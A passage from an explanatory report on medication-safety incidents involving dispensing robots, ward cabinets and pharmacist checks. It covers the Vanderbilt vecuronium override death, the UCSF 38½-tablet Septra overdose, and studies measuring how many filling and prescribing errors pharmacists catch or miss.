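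A pharmacy without a robot also has to enter prescriptions, so not all of these errors are due to automation. Of the 99 incidents at that stage, 47 arose during ordinary entry and the checking of software warnings. Another 49 arose in the part of the software that sets up the bags, and three when the pharmacy sent the file. These 52, plus the incidents from filling and changing the bags, make up 114 of the 227 community incidents. About half therefore began in steps that exist only because a machine packs the medicines.

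Changes in treatment triggered 55 of the community incidents, and a move into, out of or within the hospital triggered 15 of the 41 hospital incidents. When a doctor stops a drug, a patient with ordinary packs can put the box aside. If the patient already has a two-week roll, the pharmacist can either wait for the next roll or take the bags back and remove the tablets by hand. In ten cases, staff forgot to remove a tablet.

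Most of the community incidents caused little harm, and 88 never reached the patient. Three caused serious but temporary harm, including one hospital admission. Patients and their families found 54, nearly twice as many as pharmacists did, although more than half of the reports did not make clear who had found the problem.

The Canadian incidents follow a similar pattern. Mistakes in the orders pharmacies sent to central fill accounted for 46%, and shortcuts around the automated filling process accounted for nearly as many. In one case, a pharmacy left the cholesterol drug simvastatin out of a batch order, and the patient's packs lacked it for a month. In another, a doctor switched a patient from the antidepressant fluoxetine to another, sertraline, after the pharmacy had sent the order. The pharmacy told central fill about the change too late, did not know that central fill had not made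 it, and missed the mistake in its own check. Only 2% of the 185 incidents harmed anyone, and that harm was mild.

ISMP Canada advises pharmacies to check finished packs against the patient's profile, which lists their current medicines, instead of against the batch order. In the simvastatin case, the drug was missing from both the packs and the batch order, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error.

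In Finland, pharmacists reported that a patient received a double dose of apixaban, another blood thinner, for two months. According to *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community pharmacists*, the patient's medication list still showed an old dose of 5 mg instead of 2.5 mg. The machine did not cause the error, since a person filling a pillbox from that list would have made the same mistake. In another case, the epilepsy drug clobazam would have been left out of a patient's bags, but the pharmacy noticed that the prescription and the medication list disagreed. The packing machine could not have caught this because it works only from the order.

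The Finnish Safety Investigation Authority examined a related failure in the western region of Satakunta in spring 2023. According to *Lessons learned from the safety investigation of an omitted dose-dispensed medicine* (Tiirinki and Vuorio, 2026), someone had paused a patient's existing medicines in the computer system, which showed them in a vertical list that did not make clear which ones were paused. One medicine that the patient still needed was then missing from the order to the dose-dispensing unit, and therefore from the bags.

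The investigation took nearly a year, partly because so many organisations handle the data. Investigators surveyed pharmacists, who considered medication changes and starting or stopping the service among the riskiest moments. The pharmacists also worried about patients who take some medicines from bags and others from ordinary packs. The investigators recommended that the health ministry assess the limits of the current information systems and help pharmacies share error reports with the regional bodies that run health services.

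Four dispensing units supply medicines in this way to about 120,000 Finns, an average of 30,000 patients each. The Satakunta omission affected one patient, but a loading mistake or software fault at one unit could affect many more.

### Overrides and the death at Vanderbilt

If a hospital has linked its ward cabinets to the pharmacy's computer, a nurse normally sees only the medicines a pharmacist has approved for that patient. An override gives access to other drugs in the cabinet. Hospitals need this function because a patient who has stopped breathing cannot wait for a pharmacist to approve a drug.

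Overrides also happen when there is no emergency. Grissinger analysed 583 reports from Pennsylvania in 2013 and 2014 in which overriding some technology had led to an error. Cabinets were involved in 449 of them. Most commonly, a nurse had taken a drug that nobody had ordered for the patient. Intensive care units and emergency departments, where urgent overrides are most likely, accounted for less than a quarter of the reports. More than three-quarters of the errors reached the patient, but only two caused harm. The reports do not show how often overrides lead to errors, because nobody counted the overrides that caused none.

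In one of these cases, an override let a nurse give a dose before a pharmacist could stop it. A doctor had ordered slow-release versions of two opioids, oxycodone and morphine, for the same patient. The pharmacist thought the combination was unusual and put the order on hold, but the nurse had already used an override to take the oxycodone and given it to the patient, who was in pain. The order turned out to be an error, because the patient normally took the fast-acting form.

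The best-known override error happened in 2017 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider in Wake of Another Tragic Neuromuscular Blocker Event* reconstructs it from a federal inspection report. A woman with bleeding in the brain asked for something to calm her claustrophobia while she waited for a scan. Her doctor ordered a small dose of Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, and a pharmacist approved the order within minutes.

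A nurse who was helping out across the unit typed "VE" into the cabinet's search field under the patient's name, looking for Versed, a brand name for midazolam. Nothing came up because the cabinet was searching by generic name. She switched to override, typed "VE" again and chose the first result, which was vecuronium. Vecuronium paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and is safe only when a machine or another person is breathing for the patient.

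The nurse took out a vial of powder and turned it over to read the mixing instructions, but did not read the name on the front. She mixed the drug, injected the patient with an unknown amount and left for another task in the emergency department. A technician watching on camera saw that the patient's eyes were closed and assumed she was resting, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing. After 25 to 30 minutes, a transporter found her unresponsive. Staff restarted her heart, but she had suffered severe brain damage and died after doctors withdrew life support.

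In the Vanderbilt case, the doctor's order and the pharmacist's review were both correct, but the override let the nurse take a drug that didn't match the approved order. In the oxycodone case, by contrast, the order itself was wrong, and the override left the pharmacist no time to stop it.

The cabinet's design contributed to the error. It searched for generic names by default, so the nurse could not find midazolam, which the doctor had ordered by its brand name. It also showed results after only two letters, which put a paralysing drug at the top of the list. The red warning on the override screen was about whether the order was urgent and did not mention paralysis. ISMP recommends that cabinets search for brand and generic names together and require at least five letters. Searching for both names would probably have let the nurse find midazolam without an override.

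The hospital was responsible for how it used the cabinet. It listed vecuronium as a high-alert medicine but had no special precautions for removing the drug by override. It could have kept vecuronium in a sealed emergency kit or required a second person to check it at the cabinet. Many cabinets can also show a warning that makes the user confirm that the patient is on a ventilator. The hospital's drug administration policy did not specify how to monitor a patient during and after a dose, and midazolam was not on the high-alert list. Monitoring would not have prevented the injection, but someone might have noticed much sooner that the patient had stopped breathing.

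The nurse made several mistakes of her own. She chose a drug whose name did not match the order and did not read the front of the vial. She missed or did not understand the warning on the vial's metal collar, "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". She also should have stopped when she had to mix a powder, because midazolam for injection comes as a liquid. She then left without checking how the patient was responding. Reading the label would have taken only a moment, though she was under some pressure because she was training a new colleague and had been on her way to another patient.

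Assigning each of these causes a percentage of the blame makes little sense, because several changes could each have prevented the death. But changing the search settings or the storage of vecuronium would protect every patient on the unit, whereas greater care by one nurse would protect only that nurse's patients. A hurried nurse could also have taken vecuronium by mistake from an old-fashioned ward cupboard, but the machine added another route to the error by offering vecuronium in response to the first two letters of Versed.

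Prosecutors charged the nurse with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and called her use of the override central to the case. ISMP opposed the charges, arguing that nurses use overrides every day and that the same error could have happened in many other hospitals. ISMP's argument is a good reason not to treat the override alone as reckless, but it does not excuse her separate mistake of not reading the label.

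### Faults and breakdowns

In the Vanderbilt case, the cabinet opened the drawer that the nurse had selected, but cabinets sometimes open the wrong one. Saskatchewan Health Authority's *Medication Safety Newsletter* (2024) passed on a notice from the manufacturer BD about four instances in which its Pyxis machines opened the wrong pocket during normal use. Four is very few for such a common machine, though users may not have noticed or reported every case. BD told nurses to compare the drug name on the package with the patient's record, which would also have prevented the vecuronium error.

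Software can also give staff the wrong information about what is in a cabinet. A US Food and Drug Administration recall record (FDA, 2023) describes complaints that BD's MedBank software could list a different medicine from the one in the pocket. Another, *Class 2 Device Recall BD PYXIS MDBNK TWR MN* (FDA, 2024), concerns restocking labels that could direct staff to the wrong bin. An employee who followed such a label carefully could still put a drug in the wrong place, and the machine would have caused the mistake.

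A patient may also go without an urgent medicine if a cabinet will not open. In 2024, BD began a recall after a rise in complaints about drawers and doors that could fail and delay access, according to FDA (2025). MedTech Dive reports that the FDA also criticised how the company handled complaints. In October 2022, a Pyxis system restarted without warning, and a complaint linked the restart to a patient's serious injury. BD did not report the case to the FDA until June 2024. In another complaint, users said that a system opened the wrong doors after it was reinstalled following a cyberattack.

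These recalls and complaints show that the faults occur, but not how often they occur or how many patients missed a dose. They also do not compare the delays with those at a pharmacy that prepares and delivers every dose by hand, where late and missing doses are also common. Breakdowns can introduce errors into orders as well as delay them. In the Canadian reports, computer downtime at the pharmacies that sent orders led to inaccurate information at central fill, while downtime at central fill delayed the medicines. ISMP Canada advises both the pharmacies and central fill to plan how they will work during an outage.

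## What human pharmacists catch and what they miss

Pharmacists catch most filling errors in the accuracy check, although the largest observational study found that they missed about one in five. They also stop many dangerous orders in clinical review, but they probably miss a larger share of errors there, and researchers have measured that share much less well.

### Filling errors and the accuracy check

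Jennifer Cina and colleagues (2006) watched technicians fill 140,755 doses in an American hospital pharmacy over seven months. AHRQ's *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*, a summary from the US government's health-research agency, gives the counts. The technicians made errors in 5,075 doses (3.6%). Pharmacists caught 4,016 of these (79%) in their routine check. The other 1,059, or 0.75% of all doses, would have left the pharmacy with an unnoticed error.

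A panel of doctors judged that 249 of the missed errors (23.5%) were potential adverse drug events, meaning that they could injure a patient. That is about one in every 565 doses filled. Of the 249, 70 were serious and two were life-threatening.

Of the 249 missed errors that could have hurt someone, 36% involved the wrong drug, 35% the wrong strength and 21% the wrong form. Barcode matching almost eliminated these mix-ups in Kobe. The errors that pharmacists caught were mostly milder, and 62% were wrong quantities, according to James and colleagues. Pharmacists caught 451 wrong drugs and missed about 90 that could have hurt someone, so they missed roughly one in six, or more if they also missed some harmless ones. The larger share of wrong drugs among the missed errors doesn't mean that pharmacists are especially bad at spotting them.

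Technicians made errors most often, in 6% of doses, when they filled carts with a different set of medicines for each patient. But they made more errors in total when restocking ward cabinets, because two-thirds of the doses went there. Restocking is repetitive, and hospitals that rely on cabinets still need people to do it.

Cina's study covers one hospital and is now 20 years old, but its observers looked for errors themselves rather than waiting for complaints. In Kobe, before the robots were introduced, the pharmacists' check caught 93% of the errors that anyone found, but that figure leaves out the errors nobody noticed.

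Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known number of errors. In one study with 812 planted errors, pharmacists missed 12% and medication nurses 18%, a difference that James and colleagues report as statistically significant. Pharmacy Times (2003) describes simulations in which an independent double check found 93% to 97% of planted errors. Participants in one simulation were much better at finding other people's mistakes than their own. Someone who has just picked a box tends to see the box they meant to pick, which is a good reason to have a different person check it.

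Checkers may catch a larger share of errors in these tests than they do in practice. People who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would at the end of a long shift, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

### Technicians as checkers

Some hospitals let a trained technician check another technician's work. *Technicians checking technicians* describes a trial in which technicians and pharmacists checked the same 10,608 syringes between November 1995 and April 1996. The pharmacists' accuracy was 99.86% and the technicians' 99.83%.

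Those percentages make the checking look better than it was because they count all the syringes that were correct to begin with. Of the 100 known errors, both groups found 69, the pharmacists alone found 17, and the technicians alone found 14. The pharmacists therefore missed 14% and the technicians 17%. If the two groups missed errors independently, another three or four probably got past both.

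| Check | Who checked | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real doses in Cina's study | Pharmacists | 21% |
| Planted errors, James and colleagues | Pharmacists | 12% |
| Planted errors, James and colleagues | Nurses | 18% |
| Planted errors, Pharmacy Times | Independent second checkers | 3% to 7% |
| Syringes, *Technicians checking technicians* | Pharmacists | 14% |
| Syringes, *Technicians checking technicians* | Technicians | 17% |

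After the trial, the Minnesota Board of Pharmacy allowed technicians to do the checking if they kept an accuracy of 99.75% in monthly audits. This standard is looser than it appears, because if errors were as common as in the trial, a technician could miss about a quarter of them and still pass.

Other trials favoured technicians more clearly. James and colleagues cite five American studies in which pharmacists let more errors through than technicians did, but warn that the studies' artificial conditions may not reflect ordinary work. Together, the trials suggest that a pharmacist's clinical training adds little to an accuracy check. The check consists of matching a product to an order, which a careful technician or a scanner can also do.

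Newer figures show how much the counting method affects the error rate. *The road to safer dispensing*, by Alivio, Teoh and Mukadam, analysed the final check at a hospital in Western Australia during 2023. Staff recorded 106 errors in 38,781 dispensed medicines, a rate of 0.27%. The most common were wrong instructions (27), various errors grouped as "other" (16) and wrong quantities (15).

The Australian rate is less than a tenth of the 3.6% that Cina's observers saw, but it includes only the errors that staff caught and recorded themselves.

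### Order errors that pharmacists stop

Clinical review is harder to study because there is often no single correct order to compare with. The best-known British study is EQUIP, which the General Medical Council (GMC), the doctors' regulator, funded to find out why newly qualified doctors make prescribing errors. *An in depth investigation into causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees* (Dornan, Ashcroft and colleagues, 2009) was the first report of the study, and *Prevalence, Nature, Severity and Risk Factors for Prescribing Errors in Hospital Inpatients* (Ashcroft, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) gave a fuller analysis.

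Pharmacists at 20 hospitals in north-west England recorded the errors they found in orders during their normal work on seven weekdays about a month apart. They checked 124,260 orders and found 11,235 errors, affecting 8.8% of orders. Panels of doctors and pharmacists then confirmed each error and rated 41.1% as minor, 51.6% as significant and 7.3% as serious or potentially lethal. There were 815 serious or potentially lethal errors, about one for every 150 orders.

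The most common error, with 3,197 cases (28.5%), was the admitting doctor leaving out a medicine the patient needed. Doses that were too low made up 10.9% of errors, and doses that were too high made up 8.4%. Junior doctors made errors about twice as often as consultants, but their errors were no more likely to be serious.

A dispensing robot cannot catch a missing order because it has nothing to fill. The pharmacist can find the omission only by comparing the chart with another record of what the patient takes, such as a list from the family doctor, or by asking the patient.

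In a more recent American study (Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues, 2021), pharmacists at 11 hospitals recorded 7,187 order errors that they intercepted over six weeks. The count includes only errors where the doctor accepted the correction. Reviewers at each hospital judged that 46.6% could have caused serious harm and 2.4% (175) could have been life-threatening. Almost a third involved a wrong dose, rate or frequency, and a fifth were duplicate treatments.

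In one case, a doctor meant to reduce a patient's long-acting insulin from 18 units to 16. The order came through as 16 units per kilogram of body weight, or 984 units, and a pharmacist stopped it. In another, doctors started the blood thinner heparin for a 95-year-old woman who had come in with rectal bleeding and was already taking warfarin, another blood thinner. The pharmacist advised against heparin because the patient didn't urgently need it and it could have made her bleeding worse.

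Pharmacists at the hospitals intercepted between 4 and 87 errors per 1,000 patient days. Much of the difference probably comes from how thoroughly they looked for errors and recorded them, since doctors at one hospital are unlikely to make 20 times as many mistakes as doctors at another. Recording was voluntary, and some of the hospitals had never done it before.

Pharmacists also can't always get the errors they find corrected. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist* followed 145,574 new or changed prescriptions. Technicians held back 1,914 of them for a hospital pharmacist, who found 448 errors. Of the 417 errors that researchers could follow up, 392 (94%) were resolved and 25 were not.

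### How many order errors slip past

The GMC's *Causes of prescribing errors by foundation trainees* stresses that nurses, senior doctors and pharmacists intercepted almost all the errors in EQUIP before they reached patients. This is only partly reassuring, because pharmacists supplied the list of errors, and any order error they overlooked was not on it. Ashcroft and colleagues acknowledge that their figures would underestimate the true error rate if pharmacists missed or did not record some errors.

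Estimating what pharmacists miss requires someone else to examine the same orders. *Methodological variability in detecting prescribing errors when evaluating computerised physician order entry* (Dean Franklin, Birch and colleagues, 2009) compared a ward pharmacist's findings with those from a later review of patients' records, a screening tool and staff reports on one surgical ward in a UK teaching hospital. The study covered four weeks before electronic prescribing was introduced and four weeks after.

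| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by any method | 135 | 127 |
| Found by the ward pharmacist | 48 (36%) | 30 (24%) |
| Found by the later review of records | 93 (69%) | 105 (83%) |

On these figures, the pharmacist missed or did not record about two-thirds of the known errors before the change and three-quarters afterwards. The two main methods found mostly different errors. In the first period, they had at most seven in common, so there were probably others that neither found.

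These figures come from only one ward, and the published summary does not include the severity of the missed errors. The pharmacist may have ignored trivial faults, or corrected some without recording it. A reviewer with the whole record also has time and hindsight that a ward pharmacist lacks. The figures are good evidence that pharmacists overlook many order errors, but not that they overlook three-quarters of the dangerous ones.

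The study also shows how a pharmacist's error count can mislead a hospital that is testing new equipment. Electronic prescribing appeared to halve the risk of an error based on the pharmacist's findings alone, but the reduction was 26% when all four methods were combined.

Pharmacists also catch many more errors when they check more thoroughly. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* describes a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous medicines, where pharmacists rechecked orders that software had already approved. They found 94 improper orders among 39,798 under the usual arrangement and 400 among 39,810 under a more intensive one. If the two sets of orders were similar, pharmacists under the usual arrangement missed about three-quarters of the improper orders that the more intensive checks would have found.

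StatPearls' *Medication Dispensing Errors and Prevention*, a medical reference work, reports that nurses and pharmacists together identify 30% to 70% of ordering errors. The Boston study's result falls within that range. Nurses made most of the interceptions in that study, so they may be catching much of what clinical review misses.

### What a pharmacist compares the order with

A picking machine needs only the order, but a pharmacist has to compare the order with other information to judge whether it is right. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* lists the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other medicines as things to consider, along with the dose, route, frequency and duration.

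The errors that Cabri and colleagues collected show what some of this information is for:

| Information the pharmacist needs | Error it can reveal | Number intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Other medicines ordered | Duplicate treatment | 1,431 |
| Other medicines ordered | Harmful combination of drugs | 162 |
| Diagnosis and other illnesses | Drug unsuitable for the illness | 275 |
| Treatment the patient should be getting | Missing medicine | 259 |
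| Laboratory results | Drug unsafe given a test result | 165 |
| Allergy record | Drug the patient is allergic to | 87 |

These add up to 2,379, a third of the total, and an accuracy check would have found none of them. The true share is probably higher, because many wrong doses also look normal until someone considers the patient's weight or kidney function. Children's doses often depend on weight. *Prescribing Errors and Pharmacist Interventions in Paediatric Primary Health Care*, a study from Saudi Arabia, found that dose errors were the most common kind.

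Pharmacists also know what a normal order looks like. Most doses are one or two tablets, so a pharmacist should question an order for dozens even without knowing anything about the patient. In the insulin case, the jump from 18 units to 984 was suspicious in itself.

*Details of oral anticancer drug prescription audits by community pharmacists* analysed 384 queries that pharmacists had raised about cancer drugs. Nineteen involved a potentially lethal error, most often the wrong length of treatment (eight cases). Patients take some of these drugs for a set number of days and then stop to recover, so a prescription for the right tablets at the right daily dose can still be deadly if it runs too long.

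An unusual dose may be a mistake, or the doctor may have chosen it for a reason that isn't on the chart, so the pharmacist calls the doctor to find out. Of the 384 queries, 172 (45%) turned out not to involve an order error. Those calls took up pharmacists' and doctors' time, but a pharmacist who called only when certain would miss some real errors.

A computer can do some of a pharmacist's checks, such as comparing an order with an allergy list or a maximum dose. Many hospitals now use software, including AI, for this.

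### Workload and interruptions

Pharmacists find fewer order errors when they are busy. Tully and Buchan (2009), in *Prescribing errors during hospital inpatient care*, recorded the errors pharmacists identified at an 880-bed English hospital on 38 randomly chosen days. Pharmacists identified 40% fewer errors on the busiest days than at other times, and each extra chart they had to check reduced the number by 1.9%.

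Pharmacists most likely spent less time on each order on those days and missed more errors, which would mean that clinical review is weakest when the hospital is under most pressure. They may also have found errors and been too busy to record them. Doctors may have made fewer mistakes, but there is no obvious reason why they would.

A study from Houston looked at errors that pharmacists themselves made while approving orders. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises workload climbs* reports 92 errors in a year, among more than 1.9 million orders that 50 pharmacists handled. According to Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely*, pharmacists made 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when they each verified 100 to 200 orders per shift, 8.44 at 201 to 400 and 11.11 above 400.

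Between the first two groups, the workload roughly doubled while errors more than tripled. Above 400 orders, errors no longer clearly rose faster than the workload. The overall rate, about five errors per 100,000 orders, greatly understates what pharmacists miss because it includes only errors that someone discovered and reported. ISQua's *What are incident reports telling us?* cites an estimate that staff report only about 13% of medication errors.

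The evidence on whether filling errors rise with prescription volume is mixed. James and colleagues describe one American outpatient pharmacy where potentially serious errors rose steadily with the number of prescriptions, and another where the number of prescriptions per hour made no difference to total errors. Neither study accounted for the number of staff on duty, which may have been higher during busy hours.

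Interruptions have a more consistent effect. Researchers in another study filmed pharmacy staff for 23 days and checked the medicines they dispensed. Dispensed medicines had more errors in half-hours with more interruptions and distractions. Noise was associated with fewer errors, which suggests that the problem is having to stop and restart a task. Brighter lighting was also associated with fewer errors in a busy military pharmacy, where the error rate was 3.8% under the dimmest of three settings and 2.6% under the brightest, although other conditions may have changed along with the lighting.

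These findings give a hospital a reason to automate picking even if the robot is no more accurate than its staff. Pharmacists who spend less time on filling and accuracy checks could spend more time on each order, but only if managers leave them that time. If the hospital cuts pharmacists' posts instead, each remaining pharmacist will have more charts to review and will probably miss more errors.

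### Noticing an absurd dose by hand

It is hard to doubt that people notice absurd doses while counting and packing in extreme cases, such as the thousand lorazepam tablets. The evidence that they do so in general is mostly anecdote and common sense.

The closest thing to direct evidence comes from interviews. In *The Hidden Role of Community Pharmacy Technicians in Ensuring Patient Safety*, technicians said they were the first to look at an electronic prescription and that they caught most errors while entering its details into the pharmacy's computer. So staff without a pharmacist's training notice order errors, but these technicians noticed them while reading the prescription, not while handling the tablets. Interviews also can't show how many errors the technicians missed.

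Linking electronic prescribing directly to a robot removes both the typing and the counting. If the technicians are right about when they catch errors, losing the typing may matter more than losing the counting.

A 2003 audit at Stobhill Hospital in Glasgow used a more promising method. According to Hospital Pharmacy Europe, the form for each problem with a discharge prescription recorded whether the pharmacist who intervened had screened the prescription or checked it after dispensing. Counting the order errors that only the second pharmacist found would measure how many the later check catches after clinical review has missed them. The count would not show whether the pharmacist noticed an error by seeing the tablets or by rereading the prescription.

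Handling the drugs probably exposes only a small share of order errors. In EQUIP, more than a third of order errors were omissions, which leave nothing to handle. Only 8.4% were overdoses, so exposing every one would still reveal fewer than one order error in ten. Many overdoses also involve an ordinary-looking amount of medicine. A standard vial of long-acting insulin holds 1,000 units, so a technician would pick up a single vial whether the order was for 16 units or 984.

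Pharmacists also miss errors they are looking for. Those in Cina's study overlooked a fifth of the filling errors during their check. A pharmacist concentrating on a count also has less reason to question the dose.

Pharmacists rarely catch an error by noticing that a dose looks strange, but this safeguard can still be worth having if it catches the worst errors. The overdoses that look strangest are often tenfold or larger, and these are among the most likely to kill. When a robot packs the tablets and nobody opens the bag in the pharmacy, the nurse at the bedside is the first person who can notice an unusual number of tablets.

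## The 38-tablet overdose and why people trust the machine

In 2013, a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets at once instead of one. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. A robot had packed exactly what the order specified. Software had warned both the doctor and the pharmacist about the dose, and the nurse thought it looked strange, but nobody stopped the dose from being given. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at the hospital, later interviewed the staff involved and made the case the centre of his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

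### How one tablet became 38½

The boy had come in for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease and was already taking Septra, a common antibiotic, at home. In the Lean Blog interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says everybody knew the right dose was one tablet twice a day.

Salber, in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, traces the error to how the hospital had set up its ordering software for children. Doctors could enter either a total dose in milligrams or a dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A pharmacist asked the doctor to change her first order so the dose would be 160 mg, the strength of one tablet. She typed 160, meaning the total dose in milligrams, but the software kept the unit from her first order, which was milligrams per kilogram.

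The computer therefore multiplied 160 mg by the boy's weight and divided the result by the strength of a tablet:

tablets = (160 mg per kg × weight in kg) ÷ 160 mg per tablet = weight in kg

The two 160s cancel out, so the number of tablets equalled the boy's weight in kilograms, about 38½ (85 pounds). The same slip would have given a 20 kg child 20 tablets and a 60 kg teenager 60. This kind of error grows with the patient's weight, whereas a misplaced decimal point multiplies every patient's dose by ten.

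The cancelling also explains why the order looked right. The doctor and the pharmacist both expected to see 160, and 160 was on the screen. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Seegert, 2015) reports Wachter's explanation that people checked the number and missed the unit beside it. The pharmacist had asked for that number to correct the dose, and the correction introduced the overdose. Because he had requested 160 himself, he was probably less likely to question it.

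The doctor dismissed a warning from the software, and the pharmacist then dismissed another. The pharmacist was working in a cramped room with three others, and warnings were appearing for about half the medicines he reviewed.

The approved order then went to the robot, which sealed the tablets in barcoded packets and fastened them to about half a dozen plastic rings. Technicians sorted the rings by ward. A hospital pharmacist told Wachter that managers had stopped having a pharmacist check the robot's work because the robot was so accurate. The English hospital that Beard and Smith describe made much the same decision.

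The nurse who received the rings had been at the hospital for 10 months and was covering a shift on an unfamiliar floor. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* reports that the dose seemed large to her and that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead, she scanned the first packet, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research study. Then she unwrapped the tablets, which filled half a cup, and he swallowed them all.

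The boy had less reason than most patients to object, because his mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure. He later complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a seizure and spent about an extra week in intensive care.

The nurse had expected the scan to show whether the dose was right. But it only checked the packets against the approved order, and after the first one it prompted her to scan 38 more. Her misunderstanding was reasonable. Wachter had studied patient safety for 15 years, and he says he did not realise this limit of barcode scanning until he analysed the case.

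*The downsides of automating health care*, a surgeon's column (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), lists findings from the hospital's investigation, none of which was a fault in the robot. The ordering program was too complicated, the nurse was on an unfamiliar floor, the pharmacy was busy and distracting, staff had grown used to ignoring warnings, and the hospital's culture may have discouraged them from questioning authority or the computer.

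Some of this was foreseeable. In March of the same year, Bokser (2013) had used another case in *A Weighty Mistake* to teach doctors about errors in children's weight-based doses, and warned that computerised ordering could make staff complacent. Wachter says other hospitals with new computer systems were having similar problems, although he gives no figures for how often they occurred.

### An accurate robot and a wrong dose

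When UCSF introduced its robots, it announced that they had prepared 350,000 doses without an error. Two years after the overdose, NPR's *Watch Robots Transform A California Hospital* (2015) reported one bad prescription in 6 million doses, which it attributed to human error, compared with an error rate of about 2.8% when people filled the orders.

Both claims can be true because they concern filling errors, in which the drugs supplied don't match the order. The robot supplied the 38½ tablets of Septra ordered for this patient, so it filled the order correctly even though the order was an overdose. If the hospital counted each packet as a dose, the overdose added 39 to its total of doses prepared without error.

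NPR does not identify the one bad prescription. It could conceivably be the overdose, since that also began with a human error, but then the hospital was counting something other than mismatches between order and product. Either way, a reader could not tell from the figure that a patient had nearly died.

NPR also does not explain whether the 2.8% figure counts errors before or after a pharmacist checked the medicines. It is close to the 3.6% error rate that observers found among technicians in Cina's study, where pharmacists then caught 79% of the errors. If the 2.8% was counted before the check and UCSF's pharmacists caught the same share, about 0.6% of doses would have left the old pharmacy with an error.

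That is still a large difference in the robot's favour. At an error rate of 0.6%, 6 million doses would have included roughly 35,000 filling errors, and the robot system reportedly made one. Most, but not all, of those 35,000 would have been harmless. The overdose is therefore not evidence that the robot filled doses unreliably.

### Whether a person filling the order would have noticed

Nicholas Carr, who writes about automation, argues on his blog, Rough Type, that a pharmacist or technician filling the order "would almost certainly have noticed" that something was wrong. Skeptical Scalpel says that a pharmacist counting the tablets 20 years earlier would probably have questioned them. Wachter imagines a technician pouring tablets from a jar, stopping about halfway and asking the pharmacist what was going on.

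The nurse's reaction gives this view some support. The nurse doubted the dose immediately on seeing the pile of tablets, while the doctor and the pharmacist, who saw a familiar number on a screen, are not known to have doubted it. A technician who had to count the tablets would have seen the same pile before it was sealed and labelled.

But the nurse gave the tablets despite her doubts, reasoning that the order had already passed a doctor and a pharmacist. A technician could have reasoned the same way. Carr's claim is about noticing the error, and preventing the overdose would also have required someone to speak up and a pharmacist to reconsider an order he had just approved.

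People can also handle an absurd quantity without noticing. PSNet describes a nurse who misread an order for 800 mg of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, as 8,000 mg. The right dose would have taken four vials, but she collected 32 from three dispensing cabinets and needed two infusion bags to hold the drug. The dose was two to three times the lethal amount, and the patient died several minutes after the infusion. She gathered the vials herself, and the effort of going from cabinet to cabinet did not make her reread the order.

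The nurses who came to help with the resuscitation did notice the dozens of vials. They had not misread the order and were not partway through carrying it out, so they recognized that the quantity was far too large. A technician in San Francisco would have been somewhere between these nurses and the person who misread the order, with no mistaken belief of their own but with a label that instructed them to count out 38½ tablets.

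The phenytoin case shows only that such a failure is possible. When a technician stops at the tenth tablet to question the order, the order gets corrected and nobody writes an article about it. Published cases therefore always make handling look less protective than it is.

A technician would probably have noticed the 38½ tablets, and would have had a better chance than the nurse of stopping them. The technician could easily have asked the pharmacist a few steps away, whereas the nurse would have had to interrupt a busy senior colleague on a floor where she was a stranger. The evidence doesn't support saying that a technician would "almost certainly" have stopped the overdose, because nobody has tested how often technicians question orders that a pharmacist has approved.

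Carr also argues that the sealed, barcoded packets made the dose look official, which helped overcome the nurse's doubts. The nurse's own account fits this explanation better than it fits inattention. She told Wachter that she knew the dose was odd, but that the system around her kept signaling that it was right.

A handwritten order would have avoided the original mistake. Seegert reports that it would have given the drug, the number of tablets and how often to take them, so there would have been no hidden unit to get wrong. But paper orders led to other errors, through illegible handwriting and faulty copying for example, and could take up to 50 steps to reach the patient. Wachter told PSNet that he would not go to a hospital without electronic records, computerised ordering or barcodes.

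### Warnings that staff dismiss

The software was first to detect the overdose. It warned two people before the robot received the order, and both dismissed the warning because they dismissed most warnings. Researchers call it alert fatigue when people see so many unimportant warnings that they stop reading the important ones too.

At UCSF, the system could not distinguish a potentially fatal error from a trivial one. If a pharmacist there reviewed 300 orders in an eight-hour shift and half of them produced a warning, the pharmacist would see 150 warnings, or about one every three minutes.

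*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. These percentages include many correct decisions, because many alerts concern a combination of drugs that the patient has taken safely for years or a risk that the doctor has already considered.

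If one warning in 200 concerns a dangerous order, a pharmacist who dismisses every warning is right 99.5% of the time and finishes the work sooner, but misses every dangerous order that the software finds. The habit is hard to break because, on an ordinary day, the pharmacist sees no sign that it is a bad policy.

CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a death that followed a dismissed warning. A woman's list of home medicines gave her dose of digoxin, a heart drug, as 0.0625 without a unit. By the time she reached a rehabilitation hospital, the order was ten times too high. The computer there did not accept milligrams, so a doctor correctly converted the wrong dose to 625 micrograms. The pharmacist entered it and received a warning that it exceeded the maximum daily dose. Hospital policy was to call the doctor about such a discrepancy, but the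 pharmacist overrode the warning without calling. A nurse gave the drug, and the patient died.

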